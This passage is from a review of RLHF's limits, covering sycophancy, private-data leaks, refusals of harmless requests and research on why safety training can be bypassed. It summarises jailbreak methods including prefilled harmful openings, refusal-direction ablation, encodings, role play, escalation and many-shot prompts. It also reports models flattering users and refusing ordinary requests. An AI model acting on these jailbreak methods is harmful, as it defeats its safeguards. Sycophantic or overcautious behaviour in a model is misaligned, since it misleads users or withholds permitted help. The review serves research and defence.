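Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues probably go too far when they argue that RLHF cannot teach a model to express the right amount of uncertainty, on the grounds that language models cannot introspect. Base models' probabilities track their accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions, so some information about uncertainty is available to train on. But a rater who reads "I'm not sure" cannot see those probabilities, and so cannot tell whether the hedge is warranted or just habitual.

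Developers have tried to give raters more information for judging answers, as DeepMind did when it had Sparrow show evidence for its claims. For mathematics, they can replace the rater with a program that checks the answer, but no such program exists for most questions people ask a chatbot. Bai and colleagues wrote that their RLHF made models more honest, but that they were "just scratching the surface" of the problem.

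### Sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. The sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversation, without anyone attacking the model.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) links sycophancy to human preferences. It reports that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. Selecting replies with the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy, such as praising work because the user liked it, but the overall effect on sycophancy was mixed.

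Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user says that bleach and limescale remover clean better together, and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. In the notation used earlier, the best possible model under the RLHF objective changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

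where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over replies that correct the user. $Z$ is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and 62 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing reply, which gives a score gap of 0.5. At the optimum, the model agrees 40% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If the same 62 raters had preferred the correction, agreement would have fallen to 8% with $\beta = 0.5$. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a very strong one in the model, in either direction. Agreement changes little where the starting model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because of the factor $p(1-p)$. Because the exponential gives most weight to the highest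 scores, a few very appealing sycophantic replies can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those, picking the best-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the questions where correction scored higher, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. The model was told whether to agree or correct, so its replies may differ from what a chatbot would say without that instruction. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that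 RLHF always makes models more sycophantic.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preference in human labels. They first asked whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since endorsing a correct claim is helpful. In Anthropic's comparisons, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

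But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. This suggests the choice of raters and instructions matters a lot, although the datasets also differ in their conversations. The small average gaps are only partly reassuring. Training can amplify a preference wherever it occurs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data.

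Sycophancy also has sources other than human preferences. Yao and colleagues found that base models moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when a professor suggested it than when an unreliable stranger did. Giving way to an objection came mainly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, while every post-trained version gave it up more often than its base model.

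This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training with DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but it grew at every stage in the OLMo 2 models. Even on the 20% of questions where their confidence had been highest, the released models dropped between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots.

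Larger and newer models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on messages written to invite sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to be contradicted, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. Because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite sycophancy, these figures are weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use. But the lowest rates show that developers can train a model to avoid most sycophancy on this kind of test.

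One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the cleaning example, this penalty is 0.5, which equals the gap in scores. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a reply agrees through emphasis or omission, and they did not test it in a full training run. Because the penalty only prevents an increase, it would not remove sycophancy that came from pre-training or supervised fine-tuning.

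They also suggest that sycophancy may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. If so, using independent raters would help. This conjecture would be fairly easy to test, and it is directly relevant to developers who train on feedback from their own users.

### Leaks and long conversations

RLHF can teach a model to refuse requests for someone's home address, because raters can recognise such requests. It doesn't similarly teach the model which of the names and numbers it generates belong to real people. For example, a model asked for a sample business letter might fill in a real person's phone number, memorised from its training text, and to a rater that number would look just like an invented one.

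Casper and colleagues list leaks of private information among the failures of deployed models trained with RLHF. This shows that models can still leak it after RLHF, but not whether they do so less often, because there is no comparison from before and after the training.

In long conversations, harm may build up over many replies. A user might describe a suspicion about a colleague, and the model might reply with sympathy. Over fifty more messages, the user becomes more certain, and the model goes along a little each time. A rater who saw only one of those replies might reasonably call it kind. Judging the whole conversation would require reading all of it, and a developer could get many more labels on short exchanges for the same money. Casper and colleagues conclude that this trade-off will tend to make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

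The personal content of earlier conversation seems to affect inappropriate agreement more than its length does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed about 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation before their test messages. The rate of inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points when this text consisted of mathematics, science and coding questions, but rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points when it included personal conversation, even from a different user. However, the conversations were synthetic and the model wrote only the final reply.

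The most serious reports concern chatbots that encouraged users towards suicide or self-harm. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues link these cases to sycophancy but acknowledge that it is hard to say how much RLHF contributed to any of them.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses to answer cannot produce a slur, a false statement or someone's phone number. If raters mark down harmful replies but rarely mark down unnecessary refusals, refusing becomes an easy way to score well. Casper and colleagues note that asking raters to select text that meets certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive or uninformative replies.

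The reward model may also respond to words that often appear in dangerous requests. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. They also mention refusals to tell a story about a trans person, and note that these can themselves do harm by treating a group of people as an unsuitable subject. They give no rate for either kind of refusal.

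The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests matters because these requests are far more common than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a model refuses all of those along with 1% of the rest. It then refuses about ten harmless requests for every malicious one. A fall in harmful replies is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also measures refusals of harmless requests.

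Developers can reward models for answering harmless requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This should help with the Linux example, where the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. It cannot help when an innocent user and a malicious one ask the same question about mixing cleaning products, because any rule will treat them the same way.

Another approach is to have the model explain its refusals, which at least tells a user with a harmless request what to rephrase. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that the explanation may not reflect why the model refused. They are right that a plausible explanation can be false, but an explanation can still help the user if it correctly identifies the part of the request that caused the refusal.

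### What better feedback could fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which improvements to RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. They acknowledge that the boundary is not clear-cut. The table below shows how they classify several problems and lists the harms that each seems to affect most.

| Problem | Harms affected | Classification |
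| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters make mistakes through haste or inattention | Errors that a careful reader would catch | Tractable |
| Raters are unrepresentative or have harmful biases | Bias, sycophancy | Tractable |
| Biases of the pre-trained model persist | Covert bias | Tractable |
| Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | False statements, leaks | Fundamental |
| Replies can mislead raters | Confident errors, sycophancy | Fundamental |
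| One reward function represents people who disagree | Bias, refusals on disputed subjects | Fundamental |
| Good feedback is expensive, especially on long conversations | Harms that build up | Fundamental |

Casper and colleagues consider inherited bias tractable, but none of the methods and datasets that Barnhart and colleagues tried removed it. Designing data to remove it is difficult because there is no obvious way to write comparisons about a prejudice that the text never states. Developers could show raters the replies to the same request written in two dialects and ask whether the difference is justified, but this would change the labelling task and at least double the reading.

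Better raters are the most direct remedy for careless or unrepresentative judgements, and the Community Alignment results suggest they could help with sycophancy. But they cannot settle real disagreements. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, and standard methods treat the disagreement as noise. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split over a disputed question raises the majority's preferred answer from half of replies to 98%, the same result as in the dangerous-dose example. Developers could model groups of raters separately, but someone would still have to decide which group's preferences apply to which user.

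Recruiting raters from more countries may also help less than it seems to. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that raters have an incentive to give the answers they think a mostly American or Western employer wants. If so, a diverse group could still produce fairly uniform labels.

When a task is too hard for people to judge unaided, developers can have an AI system point out possible errors or do the rating itself. One estimate puts AI rankings at a tenth of the cost of human ones, but an AI judge can introduce problems of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable qualities and used them to train a small Llama model. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong on the facts.

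After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked the qualities for their likely effect on sycophancy, and among qualities chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The difference is small, but it didn't depend on human raters preferring flattery.

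Finer-grained feedback makes the reward model less likely to reward length or confidence by accident. Raters mark the sentence that is wrong, or score truth and tone separately, so the labels record why one reply is better. This works only for faults that the raters notice, and each label takes longer to produce.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that any improvement in feedback would be enough. They object that developers define "harmless" loosely or not at all. Anthropic's AI judge, for example, had to choose the reply a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give, although being polite and avoiding harm can conflict. They also argue that raters judge examples without context, while many harms depend on who uses a system and what for.

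They borrow the term "curse of flexibility" from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who used it for software that can do so much that nobody can specify what it should do. For example, agreeing with the user is right when they are choosing a paint colour but dangerous when they have decided to stop taking their medication. Their article relies mainly on argument and other people's studies, and a capable model may learn to distinguish many such cases. But the point about specification seems right, and it is a reason to prefer products with a narrower purpose. The developer of a chatbot for pharmacy customers can list the claims it must correct and have pharmacists check its replies.

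## Why trained refusals can be bypassed

The failures described so far happen in ordinary use. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also bypass safety training on requests that almost any rater would label correctly, such as how to poison a flatmate. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations.

### Suppression without removal

RLHF makes a harmful reply less likely, but it doesn't delete whatever the model learned that lets it write one. Suppose a starting model answers a dangerous request 20% of the time and refuses the other 80%. The reward model scores the answer 4 points below the refusal, and the developers set $\beta = 1$. At the optimum of the RLHF objective,

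$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{answer})}{\pi^{*}(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{refusal})}\; e^{-4}$$

The original odds are 0.25 and $e^{-4}$ is about 0.018, so the probability of the harmful answer falls to about 0.46%. A model with this rate would look good in a safety test but could still be bypassed, because training has only multiplied the odds by a constant. A prompt that raises the original odds raises the final odds by the same factor. An attacker can also look for wording that narrows the gap in scores, for example by disguising the harm.

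| Starting model's chance of answering | After training, gap of 4 points | After training, gap of 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.46% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 6.8% | 60% |
| 95% | 26% | 87% |
| 99% | 64% | 97% |

Even a user who only repeats the original request would have an even chance of an answer after about 150 independent attempts.

These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training only approximates it, so the actual rates may be higher or lower. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although training changes the model's replies to many prompts at once.

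*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model, and finds that best-of-N, which generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, nearly achieves it. With four replies and a perfect scorer, a harmful answer gets through only if all four are harmful. That happens 0.16% of the time when each reply has a 20% chance of being harmful, but 81% of the time if a prompt raises that chance to 95%.

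Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, attribute part of the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a starting model that still gives harmful replies some probability. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to pull the model towards the starting model's reply to a safer version of the prompt. They tested this with DPO on direct requests and ten kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, with a small loss of helpfulness. The penalty therefore probably contributes, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

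Removing the penalty would not bring the probability to zero either, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability, although developers can stop the model from sampling very unlikely ones. A tiny probability matters only if an attacker can raise it, so explaining jailbreaks also requires explaining why a prompt's wording affects it so much.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

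Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to do several things that can conflict: continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt that brings the first two into conflict with the third. For example, the attacker tells the model to start its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal straight after such an opening would be very unusual text.

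The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format or encoding without having learned to refuse it there. In the example above, competing objectives make a harmful answer more likely to begin with, and mismatched generalisation weakens the penalty that safety training was meant to apply.

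Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' red teaming and labelled the replies by hand. When the requests were sent unmodified, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none.

One test of the competing-objectives explanation was whether the details of the instruction mattered. GPT-4 answered seven requests (22%) when told to begin with an agreeable phrase and two (6%) when told to begin with a neutral greeting, a difference that could easily be chance. The second comparison is more convincing: GPT-4 answered eight requests (25%) under rules that banned the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed.

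To test mismatched generalisation, researchers put the requests into a standard text encoding and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text. GPT-4, the more capable model, was therefore more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to role play, so the comparison does not show that capable models are easier to attack overall.

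On each model, every one of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one of the 28 methods. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Claude had resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training did not protect it from the other methods.

These success rates describe models from 2023, and Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without judging its quality. They also had no access to the models' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a hypothesis and said that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*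 (2026) extends the second cause to combined attacks. It hypothesizes that a model may resist each of several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination.

Both categories are broad enough that someone could fit almost any successful jailbreak into one of them afterwards. They are more useful for choosing which new attacks to try, and Wei and colleagues used them that way.

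Wei and colleagues also argue that scaling up will not solve either problem. Training a larger model on the same objective still trades safety against other goals, and each new capability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a message it is unable to decode. This is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but it does not establish how much a developer could gain by giving safety more weight or by training on a much wider variety of requests.

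### Refusal in the first few words

Safety training may also change too little of each reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If something then gets the model past the first token, the rest of the harmful reply is as likely as before.

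In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how often the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful replies to 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. When they forced the replies to begin with a short apology and refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model can therefore look almost as safe as a chat model when forced to begin with a refusal, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

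Qi and colleagues then compared the chat models' token predictions with those of their base versions at each position in a set of harmful replies. The predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones, as one would expect if safety training had mostly taught the chat models how to begin a reply.

Researchers started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer and let the model continue. It produced harmful content 0% of the time with no opening supplied, 42.1% with the first five tokens, and 57.0% with the first 40.

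Models usually get little training in recovering from a harmful opening. People writing example replies do not naturally begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model itself generates, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening that training could penalise.

To test whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions.

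| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a string to add to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings that control random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The drop in the first two rows is unsurprising, because the new examples closely resemble the attack. The other two attacks do not supply a harmful opening directly, so their results are better evidence that shallow training was part of the problem. It was probably not the whole problem, since the automated search still succeeded about half as often as before. The model's win rate on a helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

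Later work has tried to make safety training reach deeper into replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested one method, Staged-Competence, on three models and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the new method. Standard DPO therefore still had some effect well into the reply, so "a few tokens deep" is best understood as a matter of degree.

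A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies with the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, then examined the models' internal states. The signal of harm at the inserted tokens became clearer as the reply went on, but it was much weaker at the reply's own tokens. These models seem to have the information they need to stop but don't use it.

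### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the model. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. A direction is a pattern across such a list. Researchers can measure how strongly it is present, remove it or add more of it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern of this kind in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

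$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this at different layers and positions and kept the difference that worked best in tests on separate instructions. When they removed this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

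Six of the 13 models had gone through safety fine-tuning without preference optimisation and showed the same pattern, so the pattern is not specific to RLHF. It suggests that refusal is a fairly separate part of a model's behaviour, which an attacker can disable while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

A single direction did not fully account for refusal. Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights to remove the direction, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without its default instructions, which include safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with them. For Qwen 7B, the instructions made little difference. Llama 2's instructions evidently still reduced harmful answers through some other mechanism in the model.

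This experiment does not by itself explain jailbreaks, because chatbot users cannot edit activations. But Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search and added to a request, interfere with the same direction as it spreads through the model. An attacker may therefore be able to weaken refusal through the input alone.

Later studies mostly confirm that such a direction exists, but they also find more structure around it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same approach to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked the direction it extracted by adding and removing it. *Minionese* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. A model can therefore have several refusal directions even if one is enough to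 switch refusal off.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core that the different kinds of refusal share, with further features that affect how the model words each one. This fits the 2024 result, because removing a shared core would disable many kinds of refusal at once. However, some components of refusal remained after removal.

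Zhao and colleagues (2025, also described in *Minionese*) found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. Together with the findings of *Any-Depth Alignment*, this suggests that some jailbreaks work by stopping recognition of harm from leading to refusal. Others, such as a well-disguised request, may keep the model from recognising the harm.

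### Can some prompt always bring out a suppressed behaviour?

Those experiments concern particular models. Other researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks will exist for any model that meets certain conditions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

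$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

$P$ gives the probability of any text, and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad source $P_-$. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_{-}}{\text{new weight of } P_{+}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(\text{prompt})}{P_{+}(\text{prompt})}$$

A prompt that would be normal for the bad source and very unusual for the good one therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than some fixed amount $d$, on average, however long the text already is. They also assume that $P_-$ keeps behaving badly after any prompt, with an average score of $\gamma$ or lower on a scale from −1 to 1. They then prove that some prompt of

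$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is any small positive margin.

Experiments with Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $d$. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 24, $d$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, three sentences are enough, even though the bad source starts with a weight of about 4 in 100 billion. Making that weight a thousand times smaller would add less than one sentence. Picking the best-behaved of 1,000 replies would add about the same.

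The theorem assumes, among other things, that the model contains a persistently bad source that a prompt can strengthen. People sometimes leave this out and summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with non-zero probability. Suppose a model writes each sentence independently, with a one-in-a-million chance of making it harmful, whatever came before. No prompt can raise that chance, and the theorem does not apply because the model contains no such source.

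Unlike that model, real models change their replies a great deal in response to prompts. One can always write a model as some mixture, but it is doubtful whether the mixture contains a source that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable at every length. Nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express the negative side of agreeableness and used text from this copy as prompts for the original. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy, roughly as the theory predicts. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

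The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur for attitudes. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism occurs for dangerous instructions, which developers train models much harder to refuse. Wolf and colleagues also estimated $d$ to be about five times larger for the RLHF model than for the pre-trained one. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

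### A statistical account of jailbreaks

Su and colleagues instead divide a prompt into a concept, such as a bomb tutorial, and a query, the wording around it. They assume that the attacker can change only the query, that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and that safety training leaves harmful replies possible. A jailbreak succeeds when the total probability of harmful replies reaches a threshold $p$, which can be small because an attacker can ask repeatedly.

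Finally, they assume that changing the query can move the model's output probabilities by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region. Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's power and with the ratio of possible harmful replies to safe ones. The probability is over a random draw from the models that training might have produced. The quantity $\gamma_s$, unrelated to the $\gamma$ above, measures how strongly training concentrates those models in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot move them out of.

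The theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but whether it guarantees a jailbreak depends heavily on $\gamma_s$. If $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is 0.99 and $\gamma_s$ is 10, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 90%. If $\gamma_s$ is 100, that lower bound falls to zero. Su and colleagues argue that strong concentration is unrealistic because there are many ways to write a harmful reply and developers can collect only a limited number of safe ones. This argument is not entirely convincing, since a model can learn to give one type of refusal to many requests. Nobody has measured $\gamma_s$ for a deployed model.

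The assumption that chat models can still produce harmful replies is much safer. Researchers have obtained such replies with direct requests by changing only the sampling settings. The distinction between concept and query is only approximate, because rewording a request can also change what it is about.

### Rewards that are accurate only on average

Lukas's *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) summarises a paper written with Leon Lang and others about reward models that are accurate on their training data. In that paper, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a trained model with low regret, meaning its true reward is close to the best possible.

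Many realistic distributions fail this test because some kinds of reply hardly appear in them. Suppose one reply in a million takes an unusual harmful form, and the reward model wrongly scores that form 10 points above everything else. If all its other scores are right, its average error is only 0.00001 points. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of that form by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the trained model produces it 99.8% of the time.

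For RLHF, the theorem assumes that the starting model gives every reply some probability, and that each prompt has at least one bad reply the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Both conditions are plausible for language models, which can write an enormous number of replies, most of them very unlikely. In principle, developers could solve the problem by collecting data until the reward model is accurate enough everywhere, but the required accuracy is infeasible to reach when some replies are extremely rare.

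This worst-case result shows that a reward model can have a low average error and still be disastrous, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. The link to jailbreaks is also indirect, because the model in the example misbehaves without an attacker, so testers would probably notice and correct it. The result becomes relevant to jailbreaks when an unusual prompt leads to replies that the training data barely covered and testers never saw.

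### Finding a bypass

None of the three theorems establishes how hard it is for an attacker to find a working prompt. Lukas and colleagues do not model an attacker. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find queries that move the output far enough. Wolf and colleagues come closest, showing that under one further assumption, most sufficiently long samples from the bad source will work. But an attacker has no direct access to that source. Someone with an open-weight model can train a substitute, as Wolf and colleagues did. Someone using a closed model would have to build the substitute from another model and hope that its prompts also work on the closed one.

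A developer could therefore accept all three theorems and still try to make bypasses too difficult for most attackers. Encryption works similarly, since a key that unlocks the message always exists but takes too long to guess. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can learn from a model's replies which changes of wording are helping, whereas a wrong guess at a key gives no hint of the right one. Researchers have to measure how much effort a bypass takes for each model. It took very little for the models of 2023, since Wei and colleagues needed only a few dozen prompting methods, most of them the same for every request.

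## Bypass by fixed prompt techniques

Static jailbreaks take little skill to use, since anyone can reuse a published prompt, or a short script of messages, with their own request.

Defences against fixed prompt techniques have improved. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and counted a success only if the reply gave concrete and complete content that served the original request. The methods succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Some small models resisted better than large ones, but often because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave off-topic replies.

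The techniques differ in the weakness they use.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role play and fiction | Has the model speak as a character or complete a made-up document | A refusal would break the role or the format |
| Claimed authority or purpose | Claims a job or a reason that would justify the request | The model cannot check the claim |
| Encodings and less-common languages | Puts the request in a form that safety training rarely covered | The model understands more forms of text than it has learned to refuse |
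| Planted examples | Shows an assistant answering similar requests | The model continues patterns in its prompt |
| Escalation | Starts with harmless questions and moves towards the real one | Each message looks acceptable by itself |

### Disguising the speaker or the request

Claude v1.3 already resisted known role-play prompts in 2023, but role play remains useful as part of larger attacks. In Cisco's 2026 tests of 15 closed models, role play was among the five strategies behind most of the results in long conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

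Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* that an attacker who kept up a false but innocent purpose over several turns, adapting to the model's replies, got harmful content from GPT-4o for 96 of 100 requests. A single persuasive message works much less often against recent Claude models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, so a newer model is not always harder to persuade.

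Encoded requests succeeded over a third of the time on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but they now often have to get past a safeguard classifier too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) studied 28 jailbreaks, many of them ciphers, and notes that most do not defeat the classifiers in current products.

Translation into less common languages is harder to assess because the result depends on the scoring method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested the technique on three open-weight models. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword search of the replies, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the replies were harmful. A search for English refusal phrases would count refusals in other languages and garbled answers as successes, which could explain much of the gap. High success rates for this technique are therefore weak evidence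 unless the content of the replies was also checked.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also fill the prompt with a fake conversation in which an assistant answers a series of dangerous questions, then put the real question at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that five of these question-and-answer examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On requests about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, the share of harmful replies was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. A test for malign personality traits gave similar results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, where about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work.

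The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models. Its basic form also requires programming access, because chat websites don't let users insert a fake conversation history.

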